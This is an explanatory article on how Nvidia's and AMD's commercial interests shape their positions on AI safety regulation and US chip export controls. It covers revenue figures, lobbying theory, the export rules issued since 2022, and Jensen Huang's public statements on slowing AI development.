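# How AI chip suppliers' commercial interests shape their stance on AI safety rules and export controls

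## Who sells AI chips, and which rules reach their sales

AI chips are processors that perform the many simultaneous calculations needed to train and run AI models. An AI chip supplier is any company that designs, makes or sells them. Nvidia, of Santa Clara, California, is by far the largest. It started in 1993 with graphics chips for PC games. In November 2026 it reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centres.

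Governments have begun to regulate both the AI models that run on these chips and the trade in the chips. Some rules aim to prevent accidents and misuse involving powerful AI systems, and could slow the companies that build them. Others restrict which countries and buyers may have the hardware. The suppliers lobby on both kinds of rules, and people disagree about whether they take their positions to protect their income or because they have good arguments that also happen to suit them. To judge their motives, a reader needs to know who pays the suppliers and how a given rule could change the amount.

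### From chipmaking equipment to AI models

The supply chain starts with the companies that build chipmaking equipment. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. One of its main customers is TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes chips to other companies' designs. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it working. Only a few companies can make AI chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and suppliers of memory and advanced packaging (the joining of processor and memory into one unit) have struggled to keep up with demand.

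Nvidia and its closest rival, AMD, design chips that other companies manufacture. Google designs its own AI processors, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom, so it competes with Nvidia while also buying from it. Intel both designs and manufactures chips. Huawei designs AI chips for the Chinese market and relies on Chinese manufacturers because US controls cut it off from TSMC.

Server makers such as Foxconn and Dell then build the chips into complete machines. Most of these go to cloud companies, especially the hyperscalers, the few very large ones that buy in bulk (Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta). Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave rent out mainly AI computing. Frontier developers, which build the most capable models, are at the end of the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind can use Google's. Google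 therefore operates at almost every stage after manufacturing, and a rule that hurts one part of its business may help another.

Because so many companies can stand between a chip supplier and the end user, the supplier's accounts may not show whose demand it depends on. In its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia defines direct customers as those that buy from Nvidia. They may be server makers, distributors, cloud companies or AI developers. Indirect customers get the same products through a direct customer. If OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft, and Microsoft bought the servers from Foxconn, then Foxconn is Nvidia's direct customer and Microsoft is an indirect one. OpenAI buys only a cloud service, even though its demand led to the order.

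In the first half of Nvidia's current financial year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue, 44% in total. In the year to January 2026, the two largest accounted for 22% and 14%, according to its annual report. Nvidia does not name these customers, and some may be server makers filling orders for others. It says some indirect customers also each represent 10% or more of revenue, and estimates that one "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, contributed a meaningful amount by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

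The breakdown by type of buyer is also unclear. Of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the latest quarter, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Hyperscalers' direct share was therefore 56%, but they also rent capacity from the smaller AI clouds, as Nvidia noted in its July-quarter report, so they account for a larger share of demand.

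Nvidia's revenue by region also needs careful reading, because the company sorts it by where the direct customer has its headquarters. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 belonged to end customers in the United States and Europe. In the July 2026 quarter, customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong accounted for $7.9 billion, about 8% of the total. Yet shipments of Hopper chips to China made up less than 1% of data centre revenue. Hopper is the older data centre generation for which Nvidia held US licences. A Chinese customer can take delivery in another country, or buy products that need no licence. US export rules have come to depend on this difference between where a buyer is based and where the chips go.

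### Three families of rules

Rules on AI developers affect chip suppliers indirectly, by changing how many chips developers buy. These rules include requirements to test a model before release or disclose its risks, mandatory waits between models, and bans on some kinds of system. A developer that must wait before training its next model may put off ordering the chips for it, and a ban on models above a certain size would remove one reason for the largest orders. Milder rules could have little effect on sales, since testing also uses computing power and developers can use idle chips to serve existing models to paying users.

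Nvidia describes in its own filings how AI rules could reduce its chip sales. Its July-quarter report names the EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, and US state laws that took effect on 1 January 2026. It warns that such restrictions could "delay or halt deployment of new systems using our products", and that fewer companies might enter the market or buy its chips. The rules could also bind Nvidia directly, because it trains and releases its own AI models. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so while the passage is good evidence that rules could affect sales in this way, it doesn't show how much money is at stake.

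Export controls restrict sales directly by forbidding a supplier to sell a product to certain countries or buyers, or by requiring it to get a licence first. If officials refuse the licence, the supplier's losses depend on whether other customers will buy the same chips. This is more likely when supply is short, as Nvidia reported it was in mid-2026. Nvidia also warns that the mere possibility of new controls can push customers towards competitors whose products are less likely to face them, and that controls may limit how buyers use, repair or resell chips they already own. Complying with US controls can also create legal problems in China. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding that, by following US rules and offering China weaker products, Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers and broken the terms on which China had approved an earlier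 acquisition.

Rules on the hardware would require the chip, or the server around it, to do something it does not do now. The main proposal is location verification, which checks roughly where a chip is after its sale. In one common design, a computer at a known site sends the chip a challenge that only it can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 200 kilometres away. The supplier would have to pay for the engineering, the secret keys inside the chips and the network of checking computers. The larger commercial worry is that foreign buyers may suspect that a chip which reports its position to an American company could also report other things, or accept a command to switch off. Bills before the US Congress would make such checks compulsory.

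### US export rules on AI chips since 2022

The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department. A licence requirement obliges the seller to apply for a licence before shipping, while a review policy sets how officials treat the application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse by default. Export rules are exempt from the public consultation that normally precedes a US regulation, so they can bind suppliers on the day they are published.

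In August 2022 the US government announced licence requirements covering Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its leading data centre chips, when exported to China or Russia. A general rule on 7 October 2022 added controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence for China if it passed thresholds for both processing speed and the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links to other chips.

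The bureau closed that gap in October 2023 with a rule that took effect on 17 November. The rule dropped the link speed test, so a chip could need a licence because of its processing power alone, measured either in total or relative to the chip's size. It also extended licensing to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Suppliers now needed a licence to sell to companies headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to stay under the new thresholds.

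In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls further up the supply chain, to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI Diffusion rule. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and it added a control on the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced closed models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

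In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. The company wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase obligations. In August 2025 the government granted licences for sales to certain Chinese customers. It also sought 15% of the revenue from those sales, an unusual demand that no published regulation set out at the time. Sales under the licences were only about $60 million.

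President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the legal change on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It kept the licence requirement but changed the review policy for the H200, AMD's MI325X and other chips below set limits from a presumption of denial to a case-by-case decision. The main limit is a score of 21,000 for "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

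The applicant must meet several conditions:

- The exports will not delay any order from customers in the United States or divert manufacturing capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the supplier has shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment to confirm what the chips can do.

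The government also uses the testing condition to collect its 25%. The chips must enter the United States for inspection before they go to China, and they incur a 25% import tariff on entry. Nvidia reported that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies operating abroad, so a Chinese firm had a better chance of getting an H200 licence for a site in China than for one in Malaysia.

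Nvidia received its first H200 licence in February 2026. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was restricting purchases that the US had licensed. Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, and then Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

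During 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security shifted its attention to Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries. On 31 May it issued guidance that the 2023 licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters still applied everywhere, regardless of what had happened to the Diffusion rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The guidance did not cover remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power in a foreign data centre without taking possession of a chip. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announced a rule on remote access on 15 November and attributed the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

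The rule took effect on 19 November, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) sets out its terms. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, roughly 760 H200s. A data centre that later takes on such customers above the threshold also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

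The same rule restores the licence requirement for the longer 2023 list of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. The rule makes it harder for contract manufacturers to show that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval falls outside the controls. It also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

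## The view that revenue explains the suppliers' stance

According to the commercial-interest explanation, AI chip suppliers support rules that would raise their income and oppose rules that would lower it. This can be true even if their executives are sincere. A company that grows only when customers buy more computing power will tend to hire people who think more AI is good for the world, and to hear mostly from customers who agree. Its leaders may come to believe that slowing AI would be a mistake, though they might have reached a different view in another business.

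### Why large stakes lead to lobbying

The economist Mancur Olson set out half of the theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A favourable law benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. In a large group, usually nobody does the work, because each person's share of the benefit is tiny. A small group can avoid this problem if one member has enough to gain that it would pay for all the lobbying itself. Nvidia is in that position among AI chip suppliers. The public is in the opposite position, since hundreds of millions of people would share the benefits of safer AI. There are exceptions to Olson's argument, because donors and activists sometimes pay for campaigns on behalf of such scattered groups.

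George Stigler wrote in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an organised industry may ask a government for subsidies, barriers to new competitors, action against substitutes for its product, or support for complements, the things people use with it. In his example, butter producers would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Rivals' chips are substitutes for Nvidia's, and AI models are complements, because every additional model and user requires more computing. The theory therefore predicts that a chip supplier will oppose rules that slow the spread of AI models and welcome public spending on data centres.

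Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers wanted to use heavier trucks, while railways wanted to limit competition from them. He found that the limits followed these interests. They were higher in states where farms had more trucks, and lower where rail journeys were short, which is where trucks took the most business from railways. But the railways could still have been right that heavy trucks damaged the roads, and a chip supplier's argument can likewise be right even if the supplier benefits from it.

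### What Nvidia and AMD have at stake

Blackwood (2026) calculated in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia earned all but about $8.2 billion of its revenue from data centres in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue after production costs. This gross margin is high for a company that sells physical products, so a lost sale costs Nvidia a lot of profit.

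AMD depends less on data centres and has a lower gross margin. For 2025 it reported a gross margin of 50% and revenue of $34.6 billion, of which $16.6 billion (48%) came from data centres. The data centre figure includes ordinary server processors, which companies would need even without AI, but AMD's dependence on AI may have grown since then. AMD has also tied itself to OpenAI, a frontier developer. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, for a nominal price if OpenAI buys enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rises far enough.

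A few customers account for much of Nvidia's revenue, but their shares change quickly. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to April listed three large direct customers, at 21%, 17% and 16% of revenue, or 54% together. For the next quarter, the company listed only one, at 16%, which lowered the top three's combined share to 44% for the half-year. Some of this movement may reflect which server makers assembled the machines. Five direct customers also owed 70% of the money Nvidia was waiting to collect, according to its report for the quarter to July (Nvidia, 2026).

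Nvidia also has financial ties to its customers. At the end of July it held $47.9 billion of shares in private companies, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier, and another $47.7 billion in public companies. Some of these companies are not customers, but in August finance chief Colette Kress said Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier developers (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Nvidia records a profit when its holdings rise in value. These gains came to $23.7 billion in the first half of its current financial year, or 17% of its income before tax.

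Nvidia has promised to support some customers if their plans fail. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a data centre site in Ohio. Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI defaulted, and in return the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. The guarantees take effect in phases as the builders finish each part of the site, with the first due in the year to January 2029. They end early if OpenAI gets a high enough credit rating.

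Nvidia has a similar arrangement with smaller cloud companies. It has committed $36 billion to renting capacity from them, an amount that falls as they find other customers. This makes lenders more willing to finance their data centres, because the lenders know that somebody will pay for part of the capacity. Kress said "we get paid twice" in some of these deals, because Nvidia also takes a share of the rent.

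Because of these ties, a rule could cost Nvidia money even if the company shipped as many chips as before. A law that made investors less optimistic about OpenAI could reduce the value of Nvidia's holdings, and one that left a small cloud company without tenants could require Nvidia to pay for the empty capacity. Start-ups would also buy fewer chips if new rules discouraged their investors. Kress said start-ups raised more than $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent about 70% of such funding on computing.

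Kress argued that Nvidia's risk is limited because it can move equipment to another customer if one fails. That is reasonable if a single developer runs out of money, but if a law restrained all developers at once, Nvidia would have fewer customers to move the equipment to.

### What a rule could cost

If a rule led customers to buy 10% less data centre equipment for one quarter, Nvidia would lose about $10.8 billion of revenue, based on the October level of $107.6 billion. At its gross margin of 74.8%, it would lose about $8 billion in gross profit. The loss may be slightly larger, because data centre products probably have a higher margin than the company-wide figure used here. Salaries and other operating costs would not fall much in three months, so most of the $8 billion would come out of Nvidia's operating income, which was $77.5 billion.

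The same cut would have cost AMD about $0.4 billion of revenue and $0.2 billion of gross profit in an average 2025 quarter. This is roughly 5% of AMD's gross profit, compared with 9% of Nvidia's.

These numbers illustrate Olson's argument. A $50 million campaign against the rule would be worth the money to Nvidia if it reduced the chance of the rule passing by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Suppose the rule would also be worth $8 billion to the American public by making AI safer. That is about $24 for each of some 340 million people, and each would receive it whether or not they had ever contacted a member of Congress.

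#### While chips are scarce

In 2026 other customers would probably buy the chips, though the example assumes that nobody would. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in the year to January 2028, but that Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because it could not get enough supply. In November she raised Nvidia's forecast to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

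If this year's sales are set at 100, next year's demand would be 200 and Nvidia could supply 175, leaving one-eighth of demand unmet. A rule that removed a tenth of demand would reduce it to 180, so Nvidia would still sell everything it could make.

The loss might not be zero. Customers who expect a shortage sometimes order more than they need, so the queue may be shorter than it looks. The next customer may lack the electricity or the money to take the chips immediately. A shorter queue would also make it harder for Nvidia to raise prices, as it plans to do in early 2027 to cover rising memory costs.

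Even so, a supplier that cared only about its next few quarters would have little reason to fight a modest rule, which is a problem for the view that short-term revenue explains the suppliers' stance. A better explanation has to include later revenue, since a law passed during a shortage may still be in force after the shortage ends, and Nvidia has already promised to buy parts for several years of growth.

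#### When supply catches up

Nvidia's supply commitments, the sums it has promised to pay its suppliers for future parts and capacity, rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, mostly for memory and manufacturing facilities. By October they had reached $390 billion, and total commitments to suppliers and customers were $540 billion, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

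Nvidia may now have to grow slightly to use everything it has agreed to buy. At the October pace, it spends about $117 billion a year producing what it sells. In July, its commitments for the year to January 2028 were $87 billion, so its business could have shrunk by a quarter before they exceeded its needs. Total commitments were 40% higher in October. If each year's commitment rose by the same proportion, the figure for the year to January 2028 would now be about $122 billion. This comparison is rough because payments for capacity can come well before the products that use it, so the actual margin could be larger or smaller.

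Nvidia can cancel, postpone or change some of these purchase agreements before it places firm orders, although it warns that doing so may add costs. But it cannot avoid them entirely. The $4.5 billion it wrote off after the H20 licence rule included parts it had agreed to buy for a chip it could not easily sell outside China. Partly because of that write-off, Nvidia's gross margin was 60.5% in the quarter to April 2025, compared with 74.9% a year later.

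The H20 rule affected one product in one market. A lasting fall in demand for all AI chips would cost Nvidia more, because it would have no better market in which to sell them. The commitments therefore give Nvidia a reason to oppose rules that would reduce demand in 2028 or 2029, even if those rules would cost it almost nothing today.

#### A wait in training and a cap on computing

Some proposals call for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. One way is to make developers wait between models, and another is to cap the computing power they use. These two methods would affect a chip supplier very differently.

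A developer that has to wait can use its chips for other work. In August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that one Nvidia system can handle every phase of AI work, from preparing data to running a finished model. So a wait would mostly delay new purchases.

Delay can still be expensive when sales are growing by 20% a quarter. If every customer had postponed its orders by one quarter, Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October would have stayed at the previous quarter's $96.2 billion, and it would have lost $19.6 billion in sales. A wait would affect far fewer customers. Nvidia expects about 25% of next year's business to come from the developers it supports financially. If those developers had made up a similar share of sales and only they had postponed their orders, Nvidia would have lost about $5 billion in sales. The real cost would probably be lower still, because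 those developers need many of their chips to run models they have already released.

Sales lost to a cap may never come back. Nvidia's revenue for this financial year comes to about $424 billion, based on three reported quarters and its forecast for the current one, and the company expects 75% more next year. If a cap held customers' spending at this year's level, Nvidia would lose about $318 billion of the revenue it expects next year.

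Limits on electricity for data centres could have a similar effect. Kress said Nvidia could earn about $40 billion for each gigawatt of data centre capacity that uses its newest system, Vera Rubin, up from $18 billion with its Hopper generation. Blocking one gigawatt could therefore cost the company almost four times as much revenue as the 10% cut in the worked example.

A limit on the computing power used to train any one model would cost suppliers much less than a limit on all AI computing, because developers could still buy as many chips as they liked to run their models. A supplier that wanted only to protect its income would therefore tolerate a short wait, dislike a limit on training, and fight hardest against a limit on total computing.

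### Why Nvidia wants more kinds of buyers

Nvidia's largest customers can become its competitors. Google already designs its own processors, and OpenAI presented a chip called Jalapeño shortly before Nvidia's August call. On that call, an analyst asked Huang why Nvidia was investing in companies that were developing alternatives to its products. Huang answered that many such chips suit only one cloud or service, while customers can use Nvidia's anywhere.

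A large customer with a usable alternative to Nvidia can demand a lower price or delay an order that Nvidia was counting on, even without replacing Nvidia completely. The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* says that Nvidia has good reason to develop new customers by investing in smaller cloud and AI companies, because some of its biggest buyers may cut back over time.

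Smaller clouds are attractive to Nvidia because they rarely have the money or skill to design their own chips. Kress described the market beyond the hyperscalers as "customers with no interest in designing their own custom silicon". Governments are also attractive because many want computing capacity within their own borders, and Kress argued that they will give land and power to a local cloud company more readily than to a foreign hyperscaler. Nvidia's sales for these national projects, mainly through regional cloud companies, more than tripled in the year to July 2026.

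How much Nvidia has reduced its reliance on hyperscalers depends partly on how it classifies one customer. Nvidia originally reported that hyperscalers provided about 50% of its data centre revenue in the quarter to April. It then moved a customer into the hyperscale group because that customer's business model had changed. This raised the share to 57%, which means the unnamed customer bought about $5.2 billion of equipment in those three months.

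Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help create chip customers outside the largest companies. A hospital, bank or government that wants to run its own model needs hardware, or a local cloud company that has it. Huang said that nearly all open models run on Nvidia's chips, and that companies and countries need such models to build their own AI systems. If a few closed models served everyone, their developers and cloud partners would decide which chips the world used.

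Nvidia's interest in open models has limits. The company has warned investors that open models could reduce demand for its products if people run them on competitors' chips. It also owns large stakes in developers of closed models, which could lose customers to free alternatives. When an analyst asked about this conflict, Huang said that he was "very happy" so long as models succeeded, and that both kinds were increasing Nvidia's sales.

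In November 2026 Nvidia reported that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share open-weight models. In its announcement, which appears in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), Nvidia presents the purchase as a way to make AI more open and accessible. The purchase could also help Nvidia ensure that the most popular open models run best on its chips. Nvidia may have had both motives, and the purchase alone can't show which mattered more.

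These interests give Nvidia a commercial reason to oppose restrictions on releasing open-weight models, and to oppose licensing systems that only a few large developers could afford to comply with. They also give it a reason to encourage governments to build their own AI data centres, and to resist export rules that make those data centres harder to supply.

### Four predictions

The revenue explanation is more useful if it predicts a company's position in advance and we can say what evidence would count against it, because a commercial motive is easy to find after the company has taken a position. Four predictions follow from the figures above.

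1. **Suppliers will resist rules that cut chip sales more than rules that only burden developers.** They should fight hardest against caps on computing and broad export controls, and put less effort into opposing tests or disclosure requirements for AI models. The difference may be smaller for Nvidia than for other suppliers, because it owns shares in developers and has guaranteed some of their payments. If suppliers fought a disclosure law as hard as a cap on computing, that would suggest they had a broader objection to regulation.

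2. **Less exposed companies will resist less.** AMD should oppose a given rule less strongly than Nvidia, and a company such as Google, which both sells and uses AI chips, may have mixed interests. Lobbying totals alone can't settle this. Olson's theory predicts that smaller companies will let the largest one pay for a campaign that benefits them all, so AMD could spend little even if it wanted the same result. The positions that companies take in public are better evidence.

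3. **Positions will change when exposure changes.** A supplier should argue harder for access to a market as its expected sales there grow, and lose interest as they disappear. Expected sales can differ from current ones: Nvidia's outlook includes no revenue from data centre processors in China, but the company might still hope to return. If a supplier made the same arguments with the same energy for years while its stake rose and fell, its beliefs would explain its behaviour better than its income.

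4. **Buyers that compete for scarce chips will favour export limits.** When Nvidia can't supply everyone, a chip that goes abroad is one that an American cloud company or developer can't buy. Those companies may therefore support limits that their supplier opposes, unless they need to send chips to their own data centres in other countries. Their support should weaken when supply catches up with demand, which Nvidia does not expect to happen before early 2028.

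## The suppliers' own case against slowing AI and restricting chip sales

As with the railways and heavy trucks, a supplier's income can explain why it makes an argument without showing whether the argument is right. To judge that, we need evidence about AI systems, rival chipmakers and how companies respond to existing laws.

### Three principles for American leadership

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang testified at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls and the smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said three principles guide his thinking:

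1. The United States benefits most if the whole world builds its AI infrastructure with American technology.
2. America should always get the most advanced chips first, and be able to get more of them than any other country.
3. Open models matter to America's freedom to innovate, and can help researchers make AI safer and more secure.

He added that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply with it.

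#### American technology abroad

Suppliers argue against restricting chip sales partly because switching chips is difficult. Many AI developers write their software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and would have to rewrite or retest much of it to use a rival's processors. A country that fills its data centres with American chips therefore tends to keep buying them, and its payments help fund the next generation of chips. If the US government blocks the sale, the country may turn to Huawei, which then gains revenue and experience.

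AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, made much the same case to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025. She accepted that national security justifies some controls, but warned that countries without access to American chips would adopt other technology, even if it was worse at first. She also argued for open ecosystems, in which hardware and software from different companies work together. Open ecosystems would help AMD in particular, because customers who rely on Nvidia's CUDA software find it hard to switch to another company's chips.

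The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, has focused more on how the government makes the rules. In July 2023 it asked the government to halt new restrictions until officials had studied the effects of the existing ones, and said controls should be narrow, clear and coordinated with allies. Coordination matters to the argument because if only one country restricts sales, buyers may turn to suppliers elsewhere. When the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025, the association complained that officials had rushed it out without proper consultation and that it could hand markets to foreign competitors.

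Someone could accept all of this and still oppose a particular sale. The buyer gets the computing power as soon as the chips arrive, but depends on American tools only until it finds a good alternative. The world could also use American technology without owning it. An American cloud company with a data centre abroad can cut off a customer who misuses its service, which a chip supplier can't normally do after a sale. So the first principle supports American cloud companies at least as well as it supports chip exports.

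The argument justifies a sale only if the buyer has a usable alternative and the sale hinders that alternative. The benefit to the United States must also outweigh any harm from the buyer's use of the chips. That last condition is much easier to meet for sales to Brazil than for sales to China, whose armed forces could use the same computing power.

#### America first in the queue

Huang's second principle sounds like a limit on exports, and the H200 licence conditions already include a version of it by protecting American orders and capping shipments to China.

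Yet in December 2025 Huang had opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill then before Congress that would have made suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them. Huang said he supported export controls in general but called this bill "even more detrimental to the United States than the AI Diffusion Act", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. He argued that it would make American companies less competitive.

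These positions are compatible if American buyers already get all the chips they want. Nvidia said in 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. If so, a law putting American buyers first would have delayed foreign orders for no benefit. This argument is weaker now that Nvidia expects demand to exceed what it can make until at least early 2028. It still holds for exported chips that use parts and factory capacity no American customer wants, which is more plausible for an older chip like the H200 than for Nvidia's newest systems.

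The principle is also easy to satisfy. If American buyers got 40% of the newest chips and Chinese buyers got 35%, America would have the most of any country, but only slightly more than China. A government worried about China's military would care about the size of that gap and how many chips China gets in total.

#### Open models

The third principle is the only one that mentions safety. A university team can study an open-weight model's internal calculations, retrain the model and publish the results without asking the developer. A hospital's security staff can use such a model to look for flaws in their systems without sending confidential data to another company.

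On the other side, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from rival open-source models (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*). A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

Both men have commercial interests at stake. Altman's company competes with open models, which bring Nvidia more chip customers. Nvidia is also a major backer of the French open-weight developer Mistral, which trained its Large 4 model on 4,000 of Nvidia's processors, according to Nolan. The two men's motives don't help much in deciding who is right.

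The argument depends on whether a given model helps defenders more than attackers. A weak model probably does, since attackers gain little from it that they couldn't find elsewhere. This is harder to argue for a model that can break into well-protected systems by itself. Its developer could let outside researchers study it under supervision, which would provide much of the safety benefit without giving everyone a copy. Huang's principle would hold for such a model if defenders could use it to repair weaknesses faster than attackers could exploit them.

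### What Huang has said about slowing AI

In July 2026 Huang told the news site Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). The argument about slowing AI became much more heated in September.

That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 10 September, at a Goldman Sachs conference, Huang suggested that companies were talking about cybersecurity dangers because they had products to launch. Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed.

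Huang was speaking at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September when President Trump phoned him. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump told the audience that fear of an AI takeover was "a hoax". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, wrote that Huang agreed with the president. A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), also reported that he agreed, and that he said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue. Neither article quotes Huang using the word "hoax".

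His other remarks that day were more cautious. He praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously, but called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science". He also advised any AI company that feels "out of control" to pause or pace its work, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*. Huang considered the choice between fast innovation and safety a false one, the Straits Times reported. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that day, as investors worried that slower AI development would mean less spending.

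On 17 September, Nvidia's CEO spoke at a meeting on AI that King Charles hosted in Scotland. There he said of an unsafe product, "If it's not ready, just hold it back", and projected that Nvidia's chip sales would double (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*).

The next day CBS News published an excerpt from a television interview with Huang in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. CBS asked whether AI should slow down and how that would affect America's position against China. According to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, Huang replied, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", but added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe. He also put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%. Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, quoted a more careful version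 of the remark about speed from the same interview: "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should".

A few days later Huang went further in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* quotes him as saying that if developers really had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". By October he was telling Fortune that AI was "completely in our control" and that society should accept no cybersecurity incidents from it.

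#### Are these statements consistent?

Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, argued that Huang had hardened his position, because going as fast as possible is the opposite of pacing. Dina dated the pacing remark to weeks before the CBS interview, but Huang made it on 14 September, only four days before the interview. Huang was more likely answering a different question each time than changing his mind.

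Most of what he said is consistent. He wants the industry to move as fast as it safely can, and he wants a company to stop if it can't control what it is building. Even the 0% claim is compatible with shutting down a dangerous lab, because an AI system could do enormous damage without ending the world.

But Huang's advice to pause depends on each company judging itself. A company whose leaders wrongly feel in control would carry on, and one that stopped alone could lose customers to a competitor. Amodei wanted the leading developers to slow down together, so Huang's remark is less of a concession than it appears.

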